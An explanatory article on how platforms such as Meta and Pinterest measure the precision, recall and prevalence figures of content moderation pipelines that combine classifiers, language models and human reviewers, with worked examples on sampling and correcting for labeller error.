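# Measuring the error rates of content moderation that combines classifiers and human reviewers

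## How a moderation pipeline works and what its error rates mean

Content moderation means finding posts, comments, images and videos that break a platform's rules or the law, and removing them or limiting who sees them. Facebook, TikTok and YouTube carry too much content for people to review all of it, so software scores each item and human reviewers judge a small part of what the software or users flag. The moderation pipeline is the whole sequence, from the first score to the last appeal.

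A pipeline makes two kinds of mistake. It removes posts that broke no rule (false positives), and it leaves up posts that did (false negatives, or misses). False positives are easier to find, because someone whose post is wrongly removed often notices and can complain, while a missed post sits among millions of harmless ones.

Platforms added the layers over many years. Facebook at first relied on users to report posts and on staff to read the reports, according to *How We Review Content* by two of its managers, King and Gotimer (2020). The digital-rights group EFF (2026) traces the automated side back to spam filters, keyword blacklists and hash-matching, in which software compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that AI had flagged 99% of the ISIS and Al Qaida content Facebook removed before any person saw it. That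 percentage doesn't measure how much such content Facebook missed. The pandemic then cut the number of human moderators at work, and in August 2020 King and Gotimer announced that Facebook would use automated systems first for all types of violation. In 2025 large language models began to take over reviewers' work. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was using them to clear harmless posts out of review queues, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), and Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, reported a similar change at TikTok.

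### From score to appeal

Suppose someone writes a comment that might be a threat. A classifier, software that estimates how likely an item is to break a given rule, gives the comment a score, often between 0 and 1. The score has no effect by itself. At Meta, for example, one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a review team, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022).

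That second step depends on thresholds, the scores above which the platform acts. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022 and describe two thresholds for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above the lower threshold, so that readers saw them only if they switched to a view of all comments. It immediately deleted those above the higher threshold and warned their authors. User reports could still lead to the removal of comments that scored below a threshold, and other systems could exempt comments that scored above one.

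Human reviewers handle the posts that fall between near-certain violations and plainly harmless material. King and Gotimer describe a system that may remove a post it scores as a near-certain violation and otherwise ranks the post for human review. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation software, lists three other arrangements: a person decides using the score as a guide, a person sees only the items close to the threshold, or the software acts alone, which the study describes as suited to sites with few resources. A threshold can also be used to exclude harmless posts from review. In one set-up in *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022), software skips the many new posts it scores as clearly innocent, and moderators check the rest. Badly placed thresholds cause wrongful removals when software removes posts and missed violations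 when it skips them.

Newer pipelines run several classifiers in sequence. The video system in *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) places a router before a language model that can also interpret images, which keeps computing costs affordable. The paper lists as a limitation that the system can miss content the router fails to pass on. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) addresses the end of such a sequence, where a language model has made a decision and the platform must either accept it or escalate to a person. The proposed method trains a second model to estimate, from the first model's output, how far to trust that decision.

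User reports also send items to the review queue. A report or a classifier's score produces a flag, a signal that an item may break a rule. According to *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), an account of Facebook's review system by its own researchers, each flag at Facebook creates a "job" for a reviewer, and two users who report the same post at different times create two jobs. An error rate per job can therefore differ from an error rate per post, and anyone who publishes an error rate should state which it is. User reports are also a noisy signal. On the Polish site Wykop.pl, users report roughly 2% to 5% of all content, or 30,000 to 60,000 submissions a month, and 49% of what they report is within the rules (*BAN-PL*, 2023).

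A queue groups similar jobs, for example suspected hate speech from one market. A reviewer, or moderator, takes a job and marks the post as benign, passes it to a colleague or acts against it. This can take anything from a few seconds to many minutes. Meta sends posts that need context to people with the right language and subject knowledge, who can escalate them further, according to its *How review teams work* (2024). At Wykop.pl, five moderators judge each reported item independently and the majority decides. Meta also trains its classifiers on reviewers' decisions, so a mistake that reviewers make consistently can end up in the classifiers' scores.

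The last stage is the appeal, in which the author of a removed post asks the platform to reconsider, and the platform may reverse its decision. On Wykop.pl, the moderation team reassesses the item first, and a further appeal goes to the site's administrators. Appeals can correct wrongful removals but not missed rule-breaking posts that nobody flagged, because there is no decision to appeal.

### The basic measures

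Counting mistakes requires a reference label, the judgment treated as correct, which usually comes from an expert or several reviewers. This label can change even when the content doesn't. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the share of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the change to new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how its staff labelled the samples.

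Once every post has a reference label, it belongs in one of four groups:

- true positives (TP): rule-breaking posts that the pipeline removed
- false positives (FP): innocent posts that it removed
- false negatives (FN): rule-breaking posts that it left up
- true negatives (TN): innocent posts that it left up

The usual measures are all ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
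| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of removed posts that did break the rules |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of rule-breaking posts that the pipeline removed |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of innocent posts that the pipeline removed |
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | Share of all posts that break the rules |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | Share of all posts that the pipeline treated correctly |

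Precision and the false positive rate both track wrongful removals, but over very different denominators. Meta's figures for the third quarter of 2025 show how far apart the results can lie. About one in ten removals was a mistake, and so was the removal of less than one in a thousand of all items produced, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Those are the same mistakes. (The second figure divides by all content, not by innocent content alone, but when nearly everything is innocent the two hardly differ.)

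Prevalence figures also need caution, because the formula above counts posts before the pipeline removes any, while platforms usually publish a share of views. Makhijani and colleagues report, for example, that hate speech made up 0.10% to 0.11% of content views on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020. A share of views gives more weight to posts that more people saw. It also measures what users saw while the pipeline was running, so a low figure may reflect good moderation, well-behaved users or both. These are hard to separate because moderation changes behaviour. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking in threads of up to 20 comments, even among other participants.

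### A million posts

In an invented example, users publish 1,000,000 posts, of which 3,000 break the rules. Software removes 1,200 posts automatically, 1,140 of them correctly. Another 4,000 go to the review queue, and 900 of those break the rules. Reviewers remove 85% of the violating posts they see and mistakenly remove 5% of the posts that follow the rules.

The queue holds 900 violating and 3,100 non-violating posts. Reviewers therefore correctly remove 0.85 × 900 = 765 posts, wrongly remove 0.05 × 3,100 = 155, and approve 135 violating posts. The remaining 994,800 posts are never flagged. The first two groups contain 1,140 + 900 = 2,040 of the 3,000 violating posts, so this last group contains the other 960.

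| Where the post went | Posts | Breaking the rules | Rightly removed | Wrongly removed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic removal | 1,200 | 1,140 | 1,140 | 60 | 0 |
| Review queue | 4,000 | 900 | 765 | 155 | 135 |
| No flag | 994,800 | 960 | 0 | 0 | 960 |
| Whole pipeline | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 1,905 | 215 | 1,095 |

That leaves 996,785 innocent posts untouched. The measures for the whole pipeline, before any appeals, follow:

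- Precision = 1,905 / 2,120 = 89.9%
- Recall = 1,905 / 3,000 = 63.5%
- False positive rate = 215 / 997,000 = 0.02%
- Prevalence = 3,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.3%
- Accuracy = (1,905 + 996,785) / 1,000,000 = 99.87%

The pipeline in the example has an accuracy of 99.87%, yet it leaves up more than a third of the violating posts. Its accuracy is high because it correctly leaves up 996,785 non-violating posts, which far outnumber all the others. A platform that removed nothing would have an accuracy of 99.70%, only 0.17 percentage points lower.

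Accuracy also doesn't distinguish wrongful removals from missed violations, though the difference matters to users. If the two counts were swapped, so that the platform wrongly removed 1,095 posts and missed 215, accuracy would still be 99.87%, but precision would fall to 71.8% and recall would rise to 92.8%.

### What "accuracy" should mean

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) argue that regulators should interpret "accuracy" as precision and recall. They warn that if the law leaves the term open, each platform can choose the metric that makes it look best.

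To support their statistical case, they built a crude filter that removed comments containing any of ten keywords and tested it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 5.9% of which human annotators had labelled toxic. The filter removed about 57,000 comments, some 33,000 of them toxic. Its precision was 58% and its recall 33%. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but removing no comments would have been about 94% accurate.

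The DSA does not define accuracy, so Wei and colleagues base their legal argument on the EU's AI Act and the expert guidelines that inspired it. A footnote in the guidelines says that accuracy may not be the most appropriate metric for every application and mentions false positives and false negatives as alternatives. Wei and colleagues then link precision to freedom of expression, because every false positive interferes with that right, and recall to the right to non-discrimination, because every false negative is a failure to act against discriminatory content. On this reading, precision and recall together show how a platform has balanced the two rights.

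The second half of that pairing fits hate speech much better than spam or fraud, where discrimination is rarely the issue. An argument by analogy from one statute to another also does not bind a regulator, and the draft reporting templates that Wei and colleagues discuss simply listed an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". But the statistical point does not depend on the legal one and holds wherever violations are rare.

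Precision and recall can be calculated over different sets of posts. Wei and colleagues suggest using either all visible content or only the content that users have reported, and the choice can change the result a great deal. In the example, a platform could truthfully publish any of three figures as "recall": 63.5% over all posts, 93.4% (1,905 / 2,040) over the posts that the software removed or queued, or 85% over the review queue alone.

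The term "false negative rate" can also cause confusion. Wei and colleagues use it for the share of visible posts that break the rules, which in the example is 1,095 / 997,880, or 0.11%. Elsewhere it usually means the share of violating posts that the system missed, which here is 36.5%. Both quantities are legitimate, but in this example they differ by a factor of more than 300.

A platform can trade precision against recall by changing a threshold. Suppose the platform in the example lowers its threshold for review, which adds 4,000 posts to the queue, 300 of them violating. If the reviewers' error rates stay the same, they correctly remove 255 more posts and wrongly remove 185 more. Recall rises to 72.0%, precision drops to 84.4%, and the reviewers' workload doubles. In early 2025, Meta instead raised the thresholds of its automated systems as one of several steps to reduce wrongful removals.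 Which direction is better depends on the rule, since a missed threat of violence and a missed insult do different amounts of harm.

### Which layer made the mistake

Of the 1,095 misses in the example, 960 never reached a person and 135 reached one who let them pass. So nearly nine in ten misses happened before any human judgment, and no amount of training for reviewers would have caught them. The recall of the whole pipeline splits up accordingly:

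Recall = (share removed automatically) + (share sent to review) × (reviewers' recall)

With the example's numbers, that is 0.38 + 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.635. Flawless reviewers would raise it only to 0.68, because reviewers don't see the other 32% of violating posts until a classifier or a user flags them.

Wrongful removals, by contrast, came mostly from the reviewers, who made 155 of the 215, although they removed only 5% of the innocent posts they saw. Precision is 95% for the automatic layer and 83.2% for the reviewers, but this doesn't show that the reviewers are worse at judging posts, because the two handled different ones. The software acted alone only on posts it scored as near-certain violations, while the reviewers got the doubtful ones, more than three quarters of which were innocent. A fair comparison would have the software and the reviewers judge the same posts.

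Even with an error rate for each layer, the platform still needs one for the whole pipeline, because a change to one layer can move mistakes to another. Suppose it adds a language model that clears 1,000 posts from the queue as harmless, but 20 of them break the rules. Reviewers now see 3,000 posts, and they still catch 85% of violations and wrongly remove 5% of innocent posts. Wrongful removals fall from 215 to 166 and precision rises to 91.9%, but recall falls from 63.5% to 62.9%. A quality check on the reviewers would show no change, and the platform would find the 20 violations only by sampling the posts the language model cleared.

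## Measuring wrongful removals

A platform can list every post it removed, but the list doesn't show which removals were mistakes. To estimate how many were, the platform has people judge a random sample of the removed posts again. The share they confirm as violations estimates precision, and the remainder estimates the share removed wrongly. This takes much less reviewing than looking for misses. In the million-post example, a sample of 2,000 removals would contain about 200 mistakes, while a sample of 2,000 posts left up would contain about two misses.

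### Drawing the sample

The procedure has six steps:

1. Define the population of removals. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, fix the policy area, market, language, product, model version, enforcement path and time window before they compare any figures. The list should include removals that the platform later reversed. If it holds only posts that are still down, the mistakes that appeals have already corrected drop out and precision looks too high.
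2. Draw posts at random from the whole list, or divide the list into groups (strata), for example by rule or language, and draw at random within each.
3. Have people label every sampled post without knowing the first decision. If they see only removed posts they can guess it, so it helps to mix in some posts that the platform left up and to ignore those in the calculation.
4. Get two labels for each post, and a third from someone else where the two disagree.
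5. Weight each stratum by its share of all removals.
6. State a confidence interval, the range that allows for chance in the draw.

The weights can change the estimate substantially. Suppose a platform removed 900,000 posts as spam and 100,000 as hate speech, and that 95% of the spam removals and 60% of the hate-speech removals were correct. It relabels 1,000 posts from each group. A plain average of the two results is 77.5%, but that treats the groups as equal in size. The weighted figure is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%, give or take 1.3 percentage points. A simple random sample of 2,000 posts would estimate overall precision about as well, but it would include only about 200 hate-speech posts. Its margin of error for hate-speech precision would be 7 points, compared with 3 for the stratified sample. The overall figure of 91.5% also doesn't show that 40% of hate-speech removals were wrong.

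For a simple random sample, the number of posts to label is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h²

where p is the precision the platform expects, h is the margin of error it will accept on either side, and 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% interval. At 90% precision and a margin of one point, n = 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0001, or about 3,460 posts. A margin of two points needs about 865, and half a point needs about 13,830. The number of removals hardly matters as long as it is large, so 3,460 labels serve for a million removals as well as for a hundred million. But they buy one figure. A platform that wants the same margin for each of 20 languages needs about 69,000 posts, and at least twice as many judgments if two people label each one.

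Agarwal and colleagues warn that when precision is near 99% and the sample is of moderate size, the usual interval, p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, contains the true value less often than it should. If labellers confirm 298 of 300 removals, the usual formula gives 98.4% to 100.3%, and the upper end is impossible. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 97.6% to 99.8%. If labellers confirmed all 300, the usual formula would give an interval of zero width.

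### Who decides the right answer

Most precision figures measure agreement with the platform's own rules. In the framework of Agarwal and colleagues, a removal is wrong if, on the same evidence, it conflicts with the platform's written policy at the time. On that definition, a platform that bans all photographs of breastfeeding and removes only those photographs has a precision of 100%. This kind of audit doesn't measure whether the ban is just. An auditor could also judge removals against human rights law or the views of a panel of users, and would get a different number. Any of these standards is fair to use, but the standard should be published with the figure.

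Missing context can make wrongful removals hard to measure even when everyone accepts the policy. A threat may be a joke between friends, which is clear from the thread but not from the comment alone. If the thread has gone by the time of the audit, the labeller is judging a different case from the reviewer. Context can also emerge after the removal, as when an author explains in an appeal that the offensive phrase was a quotation and the post goes back up. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a new decision on new evidence, so they don't count the original removal as a mistake. That is sensible for judging the reviewer, but for the author, who lost a harmless post, the removal was still wrongful. An audit that gives labellers only what the reviewer saw will not count it.

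Platforms usually check reference labels by measuring how often labellers agree. The raw percentage misleads when one answer is much more common than the other, because two people who guessed would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the labellers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), for example, Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, flagged 22.3% of 1.25 million comments on news articles as toxic, including 65% of those that the reference labels marked toxic and 19% of the others. These rates imply that Haiku and the reference labels agreed on about 80% of comments. Two labellers who flagged comments at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 74%, so kappa was only 0.25.

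Kappa also depends on the share of posts that break the rules. If two labellers are each right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their kappa is 0.81 in a sample where half the posts break the rules, but 0.61 in a sample of removals where 90% do. A single cut-off for all queues would therefore fail some competent teams and pass some weaker ones.

Labellers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Suppose a platform trains its reviewers and auditors to treat a certain slur as hate speech in every case, although its written policy allows people to use it about themselves. Reviewers remove these permitted posts, which make up 4% of removals, and auditors confirm the decisions. The audit then puts precision at 90% when it is really 86%, and a bigger sample would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error. Agarwal and colleagues call this a shared blind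 spot, and note that the people who produce a precision figure share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they measure. Tuning a classifier on a known audit set can also make its precision look higher than it is. Agarwal and colleagues recommend more varied evaluators, deliberately difficult test cases and fresh samples, but don't expect these to eliminate the problem. Appeals are only a partial check, since the staff who decide them have often had the same training.

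### What label errors do to the result

Ordinary slips distort the estimate too, and here the size of the distortion is easy to calculate. Let r be the labellers' sensitivity, the share of violating posts that they label as violating. Let f be their false positive rate, the share of innocent posts that they label as violating. (Specificity, the term in medical statistics, is 1 − f.) If p is the true share of violating posts in the sample, then

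measured share = r × p + f × (1 − p)

If removals have a true precision of 90%, and the labellers auditing them are right 95% of the time on both violating and non-violating posts, the labellers will correctly confirm 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the sample and mistakenly confirm another 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. Measured precision is then 86%, so the measured share of wrongful removals is 14%, while the true share is 10%.

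The same formula has a larger effect on prevalence, where violating posts are rare. Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating content, and the labellers have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. The measured prevalence is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1% × 99.9%, or about 0.19%. That is 90% too high, and more than half of the items labelled as violating are innocent. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), who work at the image-sharing platform Pinterest, use these numbers in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* to explain why the platform tunes its labelling mainly to avoid false positives. Missed violations can lower the measured prevalence only in proportion to the share missed, while even a tiny false positive rate can double it because it applies to so many innocent items.

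The two errors cancel when p = f / (1 − r + f). The measurement is too high when p is below that value and too low when p is above it. The value is about 1% for the labellers in the prevalence example and 50% for those in the precision audit. Random label error therefore tends to make a platform's removals look less accurate than they are and its violating content look more common. Shared blind spots can instead make measured precision too high.

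More labels per post reduce the random part. If three people are each right 95% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 99.3% of the time, and the audit above would show 89.4% instead of 86%. Real labellers tend to make mistakes on the same posts, so the gain is probably smaller. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues compared single reviews with the majority vote of three reviewers in two policy areas, using expert labels as the standard. Majority voting raised the reviewers' precision by 3.4 and 2.6 points and their recall by 3.3 and 2.8.

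If the platform knows r and f, it can also work backwards to the true share. Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published this correction in 1978, for medical screening tests:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

For the precision audit, the correction gives (0.86 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.90. For the prevalence example, it gives (0.0019 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.001. The correction recovers the true value only when the error rates used in it are accurate.

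A platform rarely knows the sensitivity and specificity of its labels exactly, because it has to estimate them from a second sample with better labels. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) shows how much uncertainty this can add. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid HIV test. A separate validation study put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%, and correcting for these error rates lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty came from the specificity, because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV.

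Labeller error is easier to correct for when measuring precision than when measuring prevalence. Suppose the platform sends 500 of its 3,460 sampled removals to experts to measure how often its labellers err. The interval widens from 1.2 points either side of the uncorrected 86% to about 2.5 points either side of the corrected 90%, but it is now centred in the right place. For prevalence, the platform needs expert labels on many thousands of innocent posts to establish that labellers wrongly flag one in 1,000. If it believed the rate was 0.2% when it was 0.1%, the corrected prevalence in the example would fall below zero.

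A negative result at least exposes the error, since no true prevalence could have produced it. Precision figures have a similar limit. If labellers recognise only 95% of violations and wrongly confirm a smaller share of innocent posts, measured precision cannot exceed 95%. A reported precision of 98% therefore requires labellers who confirm at least 98% of correct removals. Both careful experts and people who approve every removal would meet that requirement.

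The labellers' error rates must also be measured on posts like the removed ones being checked. A classifier or reviewer mistook each wrongly removed post for a violation, so labellers probably misjudge these posts more often than other innocent posts. If so, error rates from a general test set would correct the result by the wrong amount. Dobi and colleagues avoid a related problem by estimating the error rates on a random part of the same sample. Pinterest normally tracks the uncorrected prevalence. It applies the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels nears the smallest change the metric can detect.

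### Meta's precision figures

Meta first published global precision in its report for the third quarter of 2025, and Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes the method. Meta samples content it has acted on, in several languages, and people label each item as violating or not. The share labelled violating is the estimate of precision, given with a 95% interval. Two people may label the same item, and a third then breaks any tie. Meta acknowledges that labellers make mistakes but says these typically don't affect the result. It also acknowledges that the measure covers most enforcement actions, but not all. It does not say how many items it samples, how often its labellers err, or whether they know the original decision.

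Whether label error matters depends on how often labellers make mistakes. If they are right 95% of the time, using one label per item would understate a true precision of 90% by four points. Using two independent labels, with a third to settle disagreements, would understate it by about half a point.

Meta reported a precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025. In the fourth quarter, a bug more than doubled false positives for what Meta called a very brief period, while the rate of mistakes otherwise held steady. A quarterly average can hide such a spike, because doubling mistakes for three days out of ninety raises the quarter's total by only about 3%. By the end of the first half of 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and around 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

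On Instagram, then, the share of removals that were wrong fell from somewhat under 13% to about 8%. Better decisions could explain the drop, but so could a change in what Instagram removes, because the policies with the most removals have the most effect on the overall figure. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) reports that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of items a quarter for spam and fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. If the numbers were 300 million and 10 million, a fall in precision for violence and incitement from 90% to 60% would lower the combined precision by only about one percentage point.

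For this reason Meta estimates the number of false positives using the precision for each type of violation rather than the overall precision. It multiplies the number of removals of each type by the share that were wrong, according to that type's precision, and adds up the results. Where a category has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of the next larger grouping. *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, Nightingale's article for the news site The Post Millennial, reported that the count for the third quarter of 2025 was more than 36.5 million on Facebook and more than 16.2 million on Instagram.

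In its announcement, Meta gave more prominence to its other figure for that quarter, which was that less than 0.1% of all content was wrongly removed. Meta puts that content at hundreds of billions of items. If the total was 200 billion, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals, nearly four times the reported count. The percentage is low mainly because Meta removes so little. If a platform removes 0.25% of all posts, its wrongful removals stay below 0.1% of content as long as its precision is above 60%.

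Only the "one removal in ten" figure shows how far to trust a given removal. The "under 0.1%" figure can improve without better decisions if the platform removes less or people post more harmless material. A count of mistakes can be misleading in a similar way. In August 2025, Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75% since it began trying to reduce them. Fewer removals alone would have lowered that count. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook also rose that quarter, which Meta attributed to its efforts to reduce mistakes.

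### When the labelling changes

Meta has attributed several other increases in prevalence to changes in how it labels its samples. In the second quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose on Instagram, but Meta said that its measurement had improved and that actual views of such content had not increased. In the third quarter, prevalence rose for nudity and for violent and graphic content on both Facebook and Instagram, and for bullying and harassment on Facebook. Meta attributed these increases largely to better reviewer training and new review workflows. It gave the same explanation for the next rise in nudity on Instagram, to about 0.1% of views.

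These explanations are plausible because, at such low levels, a slight change in labelling could produce the increases. Marking about one more view in 2,900 as violating would have been enough for the last of them. But the published ranges can't confirm the explanations, because they allow for chance in the sampling and not for a change in the labellers' standards. Meta could settle the matter by having reviewers label one sample under both the old and the new workflow, and publishing both results. Dobi and colleagues describe a similar practice at Pinterest, which periodically relabels older samples after its policies or prompts change.

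New training for labellers could also affect measured precision. If it makes them more likely to call an image a violation, and the same people label the samples of removed content, they will confirm more removals. Measured precision will then rise even if the platform removes the same content. Meta mentions the effect of the new training only for prevalence.

Companies now use software for some of the labelling. In March 2026 Meta said that it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that language models labelled content about 15 times faster than human reviewers, at less than a tenth of the cost, which lets the company measure prevalence every day. But the models' judgments vary, and in one policy area the recall of individual models ranged from 14 points below that of a single human reviewer to 4 points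 above. Switching models could therefore change measured prevalence at least as much as a new training course for reviewers.

Enforcement and measurement can also miss the same violations. Meta uses language models to find violations too, and credits them with a fall in the prevalence of nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. If similar models also label the samples, a violation that both overlook stays on the platform and is missing from the prevalence figure. Some of the reported fall could also come from the new labelling, since the fall appeared in the first enforcement report after the March announcement. Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from the models that enforce its rules. Before it adopts a new metric, it compares the model's labels with the majority of three human labels, and afterwards it sends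 a random part of each day's sample to people.

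## Measuring what the pipeline misses

Platforms can estimate precision by checking the posts they removed. To estimate recall, they also need to know how many violating posts stayed up. Nobody has identified those posts, so platforms have to estimate their number by sampling the posts left up and checking them for violations.

To estimate recall, Wei and colleagues multiply removals by precision to get the true positives, and multiply posts left up by the share of violations in a random sample of them to get the misses. In the million-post example, there are 1,905 true positives. A random sample of 10,000 of the 997,880 posts left up would contain about 11 violations, which would put the misses at about 1,100 and recall at 63%. But because chance has a large effect on such a small count, 11 violations are consistent with 550 to 1,960 misses, and so with a recall of 49% to 78%.

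Outside researchers usually can't see a platform's removals, so they collect new posts before moderators have acted, label a random sample, and check later which of the violating posts are gone.

### What rarity costs

With either design, the margin of error depends mainly on how many violations the sample contains. The sample-size formula for precision still applies, with p now the share of violating posts and the margin set as a fraction r of p:

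n = (1.96 / r)² × (1 − p) / p

A 20% margin of error requires about 96 violations and a 10% margin about 384, however rare violations are. The rarer they are, the more harmless posts people must label to find that many.

Hateful content can be extremely rare. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label a random sample of tweets from one day in September 2022 and found that 0.29% were hateful and 0.025% were violently hateful. The table compares these shares with the misses in the million-post example and with the toxic comments that got past Wei and colleagues' keyword filter.

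| What the labellers look for | Share of posts | Labels for a 20% margin | Labels for a 10% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments the keyword filter left up | 4.1% | 2,200 | 9,000 |
| Hateful tweets | 0.29% | 33,000 | 132,000 |
| Misses in the million-post example | 0.11% | 87,000 | 350,000 |
| Violent hateful tweets | 0.025% | 384,000 | 1,540,000 |

At a prevalence of 0.29%, finding 400 violations takes about 138,000 labels (400 / 0.0029). If the platform had removed half of those 400, the recall estimate would be 50%, plus or minus about five percentage points.

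Even the looser margin can be useful. Wei and colleagues calculate that knowing the keyword filter's misses to within 20% would place its recall between 28.9% and 37.9%, which is enough to show that it missed most toxic comments. Labellers' false positives can weaken this conclusion, since they inflate the count of misses just as they inflate prevalence.

### Sampling where violations are likely

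A cheaper design uses a classifier's scores to choose which posts to label. The platform labels a large share of the high-scoring posts and a small share of the rest, then weights the results to correct for the difference. If it labels one in two high-scoring posts and one in 1,000 low-scoring posts, each violation it finds counts as two in the first group and as 1,000 in the second. People still decide which posts are violations, so a poor classifier makes the estimate less certain but doesn't bias it.

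Pinterest's daily measure of prevalence works this way. Dobi and colleagues give each item the weight

w = views × (score + ε)

where ε is a small positive number, and draw items with probability q proportional to w. The estimated share of views that go to violations is then the sum of views / q over the violating items in the sample, divided by the same sum over all items in it. (For a share of posts, 1 replaces views in both sums.) In three policy areas, the sample contained between 6 and 11 times as many violations as one weighted by views alone, with the same number of labels.

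The saving in labels is smaller than those multiples suggest, because low-scoring posts must be sampled too. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of hateful tweets were in the 3.2% of tweets that the best available classifier scored highest. Roughly 4.5% of tweets in that group are hateful, so finding 200 hateful ones takes about 4,400 labels. Only about 0.15% of the remaining tweets are hateful, so finding another 200 takes about 134,000. Dividing labels between the two groups as efficiently as possible would take about a third fewer labels than simple random sampling. Wei and colleagues got a similar result in simulations on news comments, where the best sampling choices saved up to half of the labelling. They recommend dividing posts into equal-sized groups by score, labelling a few in each as a pilot, and then labelling more in the groups where the pilot results vary most.

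Score-based sampling can also make estimates less precise. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) reports that stratified sampling cut the variance of accuracy estimates by over 65% in some cases, but warns that badly chosen strata can do worse than a simple random sample. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting the sample by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, and squaring the score narrowed it by about a further 15%. But raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as the plain score did. The sample then included few low-scoring items, and each of them counted very heavily in the estimate.

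The more serious failure occurs when the classifier doesn't recognise one kind of violation. Suppose that 365 of the 1,095 misses in the million-post example use new slang that the scoring model doesn't recognise. The other 730 are among the 20,000 posts the model scores highest, and the slang posts are scattered among the remaining 977,880. The platform labels 9,000 of the top posts and 1,000 of the rest. There is about a 70% chance that those 1,000 include no slang posts, in which case the platform estimates 730 misses and a recall of 72% instead of the true 63.5%. Otherwise, it usually finds exactly one, counts it as 978 misses, and estimates a recall of 53%. The estimated number of misses is correct on average over many samples, but a platform that draws only one will probably overestimate its recall.

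The confidence interval may not reveal the problem. When the low-scoring sample contains no violations, the usual formula again gives that part of the estimate a zero-width interval, although finding zero in 1,000 is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.3%, or 2,900 misses. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) proposes a framework that adapts the sampling as labels come in, but it can't use labels to direct sampling towards a kind of violation that nobody has yet found.

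At Pinterest, ε gives every item a chance of being sampled, and items without a score are assigned a typical one. A platform that excluded low-scoring posts would always overstate recall, however many posts it labelled. Dobi and colleagues also simulated a score that had become much worse at separating violations from other content. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the intervals widened by up to 63%. The simulation weakened the score in general, so it did not test a score that misses one particular kind of violation.

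The choice of score matters too. The platform's enforcement classifier has already passed most of the posts left up, so its scores are likely to be least informative for those posts. Scores from a separately trained model would help, and so would reserving some of the labels for a plain random sample.

### Proactive rate, prevalence and the Facebook leaks

Few platforms publish recall, and readers often mistake other figures for it, including the proactive rate, which is the share of removed items that the platform found before any user reported them. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) reports that Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% to over 97%. Rosen, then the company's vice president of integrity, acknowledged that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". It is calculated only from removed posts, so violating posts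 that stay up don't affect it.

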